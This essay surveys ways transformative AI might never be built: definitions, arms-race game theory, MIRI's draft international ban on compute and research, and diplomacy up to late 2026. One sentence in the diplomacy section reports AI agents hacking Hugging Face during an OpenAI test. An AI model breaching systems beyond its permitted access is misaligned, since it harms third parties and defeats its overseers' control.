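# Ways Transformative AI Might Never Be Built

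## What "never built" means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It might never be built, though most people who write about it ask when it will arrive. Governments could ban it by treaty, or the countries able to build it could each decline to, out of caution or moral conviction. The engineering could prove too difficult for anyone. Economic growth could end, and research budgets could disappear as a result. Or a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, could destroy civilisation first.

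Any of these five routes could slow AI down. Halting it permanently is much harder, because it requires that nobody anywhere ever builds transformative AI. How much harder depends partly on what counts as transformative AI.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a second definition with three ways to qualify. AI systems qualify if they could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size. They also qualify if they could do,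 at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages. Finally, a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, qualifies if it becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition underrated the change it describes, taking it to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business writing, a far smaller change. To show the scale, the organisation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the changes after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, addressed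 the same confusion by proposing three grades. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most of life, as electricity did. Only the top grade, "radically transformative" AI, matches what Karnofsky had in mind.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also wrote their definitions in terms of potential, whereas Karnofsky's first definition requires the transition to happen. The difference affects what counts as "built". Suppose a laboratory finishes a system that could replace every scientist alive, and a frightened government keeps it switched off. The outside world hasn't changed, but the laboratory has built the system, and anyone who steals the files can turn it on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." For the question of a permanent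 halt, it therefore makes more sense to define transformative AI by its potential.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a bar that is easier to measure. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity by at least three to five times historical averages. RAND describes total factor productivity growth as the growth that remains after subtracting the effects of longer working hours and more capital, so it roughly measures technical progress. This bar is probably lower than Karnofsky's, because productivity could grow at three times its usual rate for ten years without remaking civilisation.

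The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what a machine can do, regardless of its effect on the world. AGI commonly means a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter, cited in 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), uses a more commercial definition: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual fields. Karnofsky expected that either one would probably count as transformative AI. But transformative AI need not be either one, since a system that excelled at a few sciences and was useless at everything else might still set off another industrial revolution.

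Whether a deal stops advanced AI depends on which kind of AI is meant, as a scenario from July 2026 shows. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a plan in which the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. In the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the slowdown still comes with economic growth "roughly doubling every year". In the 2030s, the deal stops superintelligence for as long as it holds, but it doesn't stop transformative AI, because an economy growing like that is already going through a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. We can't tell from the growth figure alone whether AGI has been built, since that depends on which kinds of system are doing the work. Transformative AI is the widest of the three categories and so the hardest to halt, and it could arrive even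 if a ban on superintelligence succeeded completely.

### How close AI had come by December 2026

Some readers will suspect that transformative AI already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

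The abilities behind the announcements are real. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

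Office work has gone less smoothly. 吴 compares Astra's 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test with its 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which is closer to real business processes. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The same article describes a San Francisco shop, managed solely by an AI, that fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

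This record is uneven when measured against Karnofsky's three tests. Machines now do some of what scientists do at the highest level, which brings them close to meeting the first test. The second test, which covers most of the world's jobs, looks much further off. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, said in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that transformative AI was likely a decade away.

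Open Philanthropy remarks, however, that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but certain by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen and people could have seen little of them. If the AI models of 2026 are comparable to the steam engines of that time, we have already partly crossed the threshold, and a permanent halt may no longer be possible.

### Delay and permanent halt

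A treaty that holds for 40 years and then lapses is a delay, even if it had seemed secure. Human extinction before the technology exists is a permanent halt. A catastrophe caused by transformative AI itself is neither, because the technology has already been built. A plague that terrorists design with the help of a weaker AI is a less clear case, but it counts as a permanent halt if that AI was not transformative.

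Most people who want to stop AI want only to delay it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Futures Project believe people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait and with genetically engineered geniuses to help.

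Few people argue that transformative AI should never be built at all. H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, described a future of more than 10,000 years in which humans stay the dominant intelligence and no one builds AGI, and asked why so few people wanted it. After reading the replies, H.F. stopped believing that anyone could stall technology permanently.

"Pause" and "moratorium" are often used as synonyms, but development resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in force until someone decides to lift it, and perhaps nobody ever does. Bostrom worries that a halt meant to be short could become a "de facto permaban". Each time the agreed date arrives, those in charge may think "not today", or a new generation may have taken over with its own reasons to wait. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases. But a single international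 body with wide discretion over the timing would not face that pressure.

A halt intended to be permanent can also turn out to be only a delay, and even a small yearly risk of collapse can make that likely. The hazard rate of an event is the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If a ban has a constant 1 per cent hazard rate of collapse, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

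No one can tell by looking at a ban whether it will last forever or fail next spring. So the argument has to rely on credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as probabilities.

### The technological completion conjecture

Anyone who believes in a permanent halt has to address the technological completion conjecture from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ..." will be obtained.

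Bostrom's condition covers science and technology as a whole, so a world that bans AI research but continues physics, chip-making and neuroscience still satisfies it. The consequence is about capabilities, and more than one technology may provide the same capability, so a ban on one way of making machines think leaves the others open. "Possible" means consistent with physical law and material constraints. Bostrom gives no date, and he adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

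He also says that the conjecture could be false. The conjecture is useful for sorting the five routes because each one requires it either to be false or not to apply.

Another catastrophe or the end of economic growth could prevent transformative AI without disproving the conjecture, which applies only if research does not effectively cease. But research has not effectively ceased in a poor, stagnant world that keeps a few thousand engineers at work, or in a ruined world whose survivors rebuild. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive without ever being able to recover.

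A technical limit could mean that transformative AI is physically impossible, or that it is possible but too difficult to build with any amount of effort. Only the second would make the conjecture false, because the conjecture covers only possible technologies. Bostrom asks people who hold either view whether they doubt that the technology can ever work or only that it will work within some period, such as 50 or 10,000 years. When examined this way, many confident statements about what AI cannot do turn out to be predictions of delay.

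An international ban and national moratoria or moral refusal are both forms of restraint, a decision not to develop or use a technology that one could develop and has reason to want. If research continues but people forever refrain from developing a capability within their reach, the conjecture is false. Countries bind one another under an international ban, whereas under national moratoria and refusal each decides for itself, so the halt lasts only while they all happen to agree.

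Both technical limits and bans can be expressed in terms of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. A sceptic may argue that the FLOP needed for transformative AI will always cost too much, while a treaty may set a legal ceiling on the number of FLOP.

| Route | What makes it a delay | What makes it a permanent halt |
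|---|---|---|
| International ban | The treaty lapses, or someone evades it | Enforcement holds everywhere, for good |
| National moratoria and moral refusal | One capable country changes its mind | Every capable country declines, in every generation |
| Technical limits | The work takes longer than people hoped | No amount of time or effort is enough |
| End of economic growth | Growth returns, or research continues slowly | Research effectively ceases and never restarts |
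| Another catastrophe | Survivors rebuild | Humanity dies out, or never recovers the ability to do research |

The definitions create a problem for the two routes that depend on restraint. Bostrom argued that giving up a technology would have to be global and permanent, with no country or underground movement able to continue developing it. He then wondered whether the means of enforcing this, such as intensive worldwide surveillance, might change the human condition as deeply as the technology itself. Karnofsky lists surveillance with AI at its centre as an example of what could qualify as transformative under his third test, so a government that relied on such a system to permanently prevent transformative AI might already have built it.

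## The case that it will be built unless research stops

Some writers think a permanent halt is very unlikely. They think a treaty or a protest movement can delay transformative AI, but only the end of scientific research could prevent it. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture extends this view to technology in general, and his reason for it doesn't depend on anyone wanting AI specifically. Others argue that inventions rarely depend on one inventor, that AI is too profitable to abandon, and that nobody wants to fall behind a rival.

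### Neglected technologies become easier

Bostrom accepts that funding can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but he expects the neglected ones to arrive eventually. Researchers may reach them indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If every country stopped funding AI tomorrow but kept improving chips for weather forecasting and kept mapping the brain for medicine, a university department might be able to carry out a project in a century that costs billions of dollars today.

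Even some opponents of an AI race accept part of this case. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) considered deterrence in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects. They thought it could slow AI but probably not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

A ban would remove most of the money that now pays for such improvements, which would slow progress, but Bostrom's argument requires only that progress continue. The argument is weaker against a ban that also covers chips and the other research that AI depends on. He also offers a milder version of the conjecture, in which humanity obtains most of the important capabilities, so AI could be an exception.

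### Independent invention

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design the same day, so we would have telephones even if Bell had given up.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives the more recent example of the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each patented in 1959.

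The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the most forceful recent case for this view in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They estimate from NVIDIA's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They also point out that when the Spanish arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies, despite more than 10,000 years of separate development.

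In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, the entrepreneur Luke Drago objects that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, although the Maya had excellent roads. Greek craftsmen made a mechanical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These delays were very long, but they ended. Drago complains that a theory with no time limit is unfalsifiable. He has a point, but a prediction of a permanent halt has no time limit either.

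The argument from independent invention has a bigger weakness. Bell and Gray were both free to work on the telephone, so their story shows that stopping one inventor achieves little. That is a serious problem for a laboratory or country that holds back alone, but it is much weaker evidence against a ban that stops everyone at once. A list of inventions also leaves out anything that nobody made, so it can't show how often possible inventions are never made.

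### The rewards

Barnett and colleagues think it is easy to give up a technology when a substitute exists. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Nothing else can do what nuclear weapons do, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

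On this view, only AI that replaces workers, rather than assisting them, would offer such advantages. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, but a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

The sums involved are very large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and a projection from the same year of $200 billion in annual private investment. According to Drago, Meta offered a single researcher $1 billion and, when he refused, reportedly added another $500 million.

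A government that banned further development would therefore give up a very large expected gain, and the companies would have a lot of money to fight the ban. But the estimates in the trillions are forecasts, and an investment collapse could shrink the spending quickly.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that large rewards are enough to get a technology built. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution or on ethical grounds, and others that they were slow to pursue. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace also points out that a technology has no economic value to its makers if it is likely to kill them.

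Drago adds that the AI boom itself depended on choices that few investors would have made for profit. Google published the research behind today's language models, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit. He also accuses Mechanize of deciding after the fact that any technology people go without was unimportant. That accusation is fair against the claim that all technologies follow a fixed order. But the narrower claim about overwhelming advantages can be tested, because it would be false if every capable country permanently went without a technology that offered them. The choices made by Google and OpenAI's donors probably just made advanced AI arrive sooner.

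### Fear of falling behind

Even a government that dislikes AI may build it because it expects a rival to do so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 predictions reportedly influenced US policy circles, wrote that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". In the same year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

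We can set out this reasoning as a game between two countries, using numbers from Grace. Building lowers a country's payoff by 1. A country that builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. If both build, neither can take anything. Each cell lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

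If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. So A should build regardless of what B does, and B should build for the same reasons. They both end up with −1, although they would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is unreliable here because each side gains by breaking it.

### What changes if the winner loses control

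The table assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Grace drops this assumption. Suppose that if either country builds, there is some chance of ruin, in which both lose 10. Otherwise the payoffs are the same as before. The next table gives A's payoffs for three levels of risk.

| Chance of ruin | If B holds back | If B builds | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Hold back: 0; build: 9 | Hold back: −10; build: −1 | Build, whatever B does |
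| 50% | Hold back: 0; build: −1 | Hold back: −10; build: −6 | Do the same as B |
| 100% | Hold back: 0; build: −11 | Hold back: −10; build: −11 | Hold back, whatever B does |

If both countries are certain that the winner will lose control, neither has any reason to build, even if the other does. If they put the chance at 50 per cent, each should build if the other builds and hold back if the other holds back. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It has two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both build, and both countries prefer the first.

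If *p* is the chance of ruin, a country that builds alone can expect a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is better than the 0 it gets if neither builds only when *p* is below 45 per cent. If its rival is building, joining in gives −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 from staying out when *p* is below 90 per cent. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45 per cent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, neither country should build.

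Grace made these numbers up for illustration, and the first turning point depends heavily on how bad ruin is. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a general rule that ignores the cost of building. If winning is worth *W* and ruin is a loss of *D*, building against a rival who holds back makes sense only when the chance of ruin is below *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if ruin is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. One reader objected that the prize might be just as large as the loss, since victory could let a leader live for an extremely long time instead of dying of old age. Game theory can't determine how leaders compare the two, because that depends on their values.

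Abraham and colleagues derive a similar condition for the pace of development. Each country chooses either to accelerate or to proceed more cautiously. Let *A* be the payoff for arriving first, *B* the payoff for arriving second, *c* the loss that accelerating causes both countries, and *x* the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does. If it is smaller, mutual caution is also stable. But they assume that one of the two countries will build AGI, so even mutual caution only delays it.

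### Can a race stop once it has begun?

The economist David Tan appears to reach the opposite conclusion to Grace. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan compares the payoffs of the country that deploys AGI first and the country that comes second. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. Being first is worthwhile once the prize exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π), where *I* is the cost of building, *S* is the loser's share of the prize and π is the chance of keeping control. The formula doesn't include the size of the catastrophe, so in this model the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either country.

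Tan's formula still depends on the chance of catastrophe, however. With Grace's prize of 10 and cost of 1, and nothing for the loser, going first is worthwhile only if that chance is below 90 per cent. Grace's game has the same limit when the rival builds. Tan leaves out the case where the rival does not build because he assumes that the race is already under way. His formula also implies a way out of the race, since no prize would be large enough to make going first worthwhile if the loser were sure of half of it.

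The main dispute is therefore whether a rival will inevitably build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this isn't inevitable, and that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race too. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, since a rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centre. In one of their payoff tables, a country facing a cautious rival gets 3 whether it races or holds back. Against a racing rival, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country with these payoffs never does worse by racing, so their argument depends on the country's choice influencing its rival's.

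Going faster may be a mistake even against a rival who is certain to race. In one of Grace's more detailed models, uncontrolled AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. The best plan is still to put everything into safety, because the rival will probably win and gets half the benefit of that work, provided it uses the research. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares developers to cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Developers really are in a hurry, but that doesn't show that anyone should want what they are building.

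Commenting on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), which argues that AGI is not inevitable, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize agreed that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, but he did not take this as a reason to expect a halt. He argued that extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else, so they already have reason to avoid it, and that they race because they disagree about how likely it is. In Grace's game, such disagreement is enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose A puts the chance of ruin at 20 per cent and B puts it at 60 per cent. A will build whatever B does, and B, who would have held back if A had, will then build as well. The more countries and companies there are in the game, the more likely it is that at least one of them is an optimist.

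Countries that hold back because AI is dangerous may also stop doing so as safety research reduces the danger. Tan assumes that the chance of keeping control rises towards certainty as this research continues. Suppose two countries hold back because they put the chance of ruin at 100 per cent, and each year of research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. After about 16 years the risk falls below 45 per cent, and with Grace's payoffs the countries again face a prisoner's dilemma.

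## The case that an international ban could prevent it

Countries race to build AI partly because none of them can rely on a rival's promise to hold back. An international ban would back that promise with inspections and penalties. Supporters think inspections could work because training the most capable AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and which few companies can make.

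The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, has drafted such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full agreement led by the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses its 15 articles. The first article forbids every signatory to develop superintelligence or to let anyone on its territory do so. That promise is too broad to verify, so most of the other articles turn it into rules about things that inspectors can count.

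### Why the draft controls chips

AI chips are easier to track than models or algorithms, which anyone who has them can copy in minutes and send anywhere. Chips have to be manufactured, and their production depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the machines that TSMC needs come only from ASML in the Netherlands. A government that monitors these companies can count new chips as they leave the factory, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of uranium.

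Scher and colleagues argue that the coalition has to find existing chips as well as count new ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They propose finding existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

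Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to move to a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many, but hardly any individuals do. The coalition's technical body would also monitor the chip factories, and governments would have to close any that it could not monitor. Every sale or transfer of advanced AI chips would need the body's approval.

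Inspectors at a registered facility first have to determine whether its chips are training a new model or running a finished one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need constant physical access at the start. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this work, but engineers still have to develop them. The technical body could also limit how fast the chips exchange data, because large training runs depend on fast connections. If inspectors can't verify what a facility's chips are doing, the facility has to shut down.

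### The limits on training

The draft sets its limits in FLOP, with a separate, lower limit for post-training, which is further training of a finished model, for instance to make it reason better. The last column of the table shows how long the largest unregistered cluster, 16 H100s, would take to reach each limit if each chip ran at half its peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP a second.

| Training run | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s |
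|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report, approval and monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 4 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 months |

An owner who stays below the registration limit could break the reporting rule within weeks, but would need about four years to break the main ban. The two limits only work together, because the ceiling on training would have very little effect if governments let people keep a thousand chips at home.

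A developer who wants to train a model in the middle range must hand over the code and an estimate of the FLOP the training will use, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run. The technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it finds something alarming. It can also make exceptions for specialised systems, such as medical ones.

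These ceilings are low. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4, and the ban would start at a tenth of that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also be over the line. People could keep using all these models, but nobody could train another from scratch at that scale. They also couldn't do much to improve the existing ones, because *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which has its own ceiling.

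Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and too high a limit could be fatal. They also expected algorithms to improve before any agreement took effect, so that 10²⁴ FLOP would train a more capable model than it did in 2025.

### The ban on research

Better algorithms are also why the draft restricts research, which is probably its most contentious part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

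Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could undermine the limits with little warning. Controlling chips would also achieve little if somebody found a way to build AI that hardly needs large clusters, which might happen.

The draft therefore lets the technical body monitor or prohibit work on more efficient AI chips, on ways to spread training across many sites, and on methods that would bring general-purpose AI much closer to superintelligence. Governments would enforce these restrictions by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.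 One precedent they cite is a centre that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their knowledge.

The ban on research seems much harder to verify than the rules on hardware. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they would struggle to detect a small group of mathematicians who don't need a data centre for their work. The chip limits could stop large training runs for some years even if some researchers evaded the research ban. Over a long period, the international ban would depend mainly on how well the research ban was enforced.

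### Who would decide, and who would enforce it

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects the actual distribution of power, and that two members can revise rules faster than two hundred. In an emergency, the director-general of the technical body could change the thresholds without the council's approval, but only for 30 days. The companion treaty gives other countries more say. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and most decisions need only a majority.

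Any signatory could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a facility it suspects. A country that received an inquiry would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. But because the council's votes must be unanimous, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by committing both countries to check on each other with their own intelligence services.

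It also authorises "protective actions" against anyone credibly suspected of trying to build superintelligence, whether or not they have signed. These begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and as a last resort include cyberattacks and military strikes on the facility. Whoever strikes must publicly explain why, limit the damage to bystanders and stop once the project stops. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

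A country can leave the agreement on 12 months' notice. During that year, the council and the technical body may act to ensure that it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence, and the country must cooperate. In principle, this removes the easiest way to evade the agreement, which would be to join, wait and leave with a full data centre. But a superpower that had decided to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips before leaving.

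### A ban on "premature" superintelligence

The draft forbids only the "premature" creation of superintelligence, as its title indicates. Scher and colleagues want to postpone the technology, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a track record of success over many years. They would also want expert agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Governments might add their own conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

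Other proposals would also lead to a delay. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, proposed a looser limit on training in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap it at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, until an international agreement lifts the cap. He would also limit how fast a system may run, to 10²⁰ FLOP a second, about the peak output of 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft has no comparable speed limit.

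That omission matters more now than when MIRI published the draft. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that governments had to act before anyone trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control inference too. A year later, as Williams reported, Claude had helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis. A ban on new training would leave Claude running. If models like that can do enough AI research without further training, the draft already needs the more invasive controls its designers hoped to avoid.

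By September 2026, Aguirre was asking governments for measures they could each take immediately: licences, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Countries would also close their markets to companies that failed basic safety requirements, which could put pressure on foreign developers without a treaty.

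*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is the most explicit plan for a delay, with the date in its title. Its deal between the United States and China is meant to allow more time for safety work before superintelligence arrives, but the deal barely delays transformative AI.

MIRI's draft is stricter but leaves a similar gap. It explicitly permits narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Enough narrow AI of this kind could transform the economy without anything resembling superintelligence. A government wanting to prevent transformative AI altogether would have to ban many of the uses that make MIRI's proposal acceptable to everyone else.

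Even so, MIRI's ban could become the accidental permanent ban that Bostrom worries about. Fundamental changes to the agreement need the consent of the whole council, so the ban continues by default. It would last forever if the United States and China never agreed at the same time that the conditions had been met, and neither withdrew. Experts disagree so much about alignment that one side might always have doubts. This is the most plausible way for an international ban to become a permanent halt, although every future government of both countries would have to prefer the ban to withdrawal.

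### Diplomacy up to December 2026

Governments are a long way from such a ban. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation warned against centralised control of AI, according to AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). In June the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", and in July governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

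Then AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. When the UN General Assembly opened in September, the scientific panel said that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

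Guterres had already said in a speech that voluntary pauses by companies or countries would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). MIRI wants inspections mainly for the same reason.

Trump and Xi Jinping did agree later that week in Washington to set up a regular dialogue between their governments on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

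MIRI expects a ban to develop from small steps like these. In its plan, the two countries first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. They then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and other countries join. The incident channel resembles part of the second step, but notice of training runs would be more useful to an inspector, and neither government has promised to give it.

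In November, several meetings took place within a few weeks:

- On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
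- On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination to keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese account of the meeting.
- On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries.

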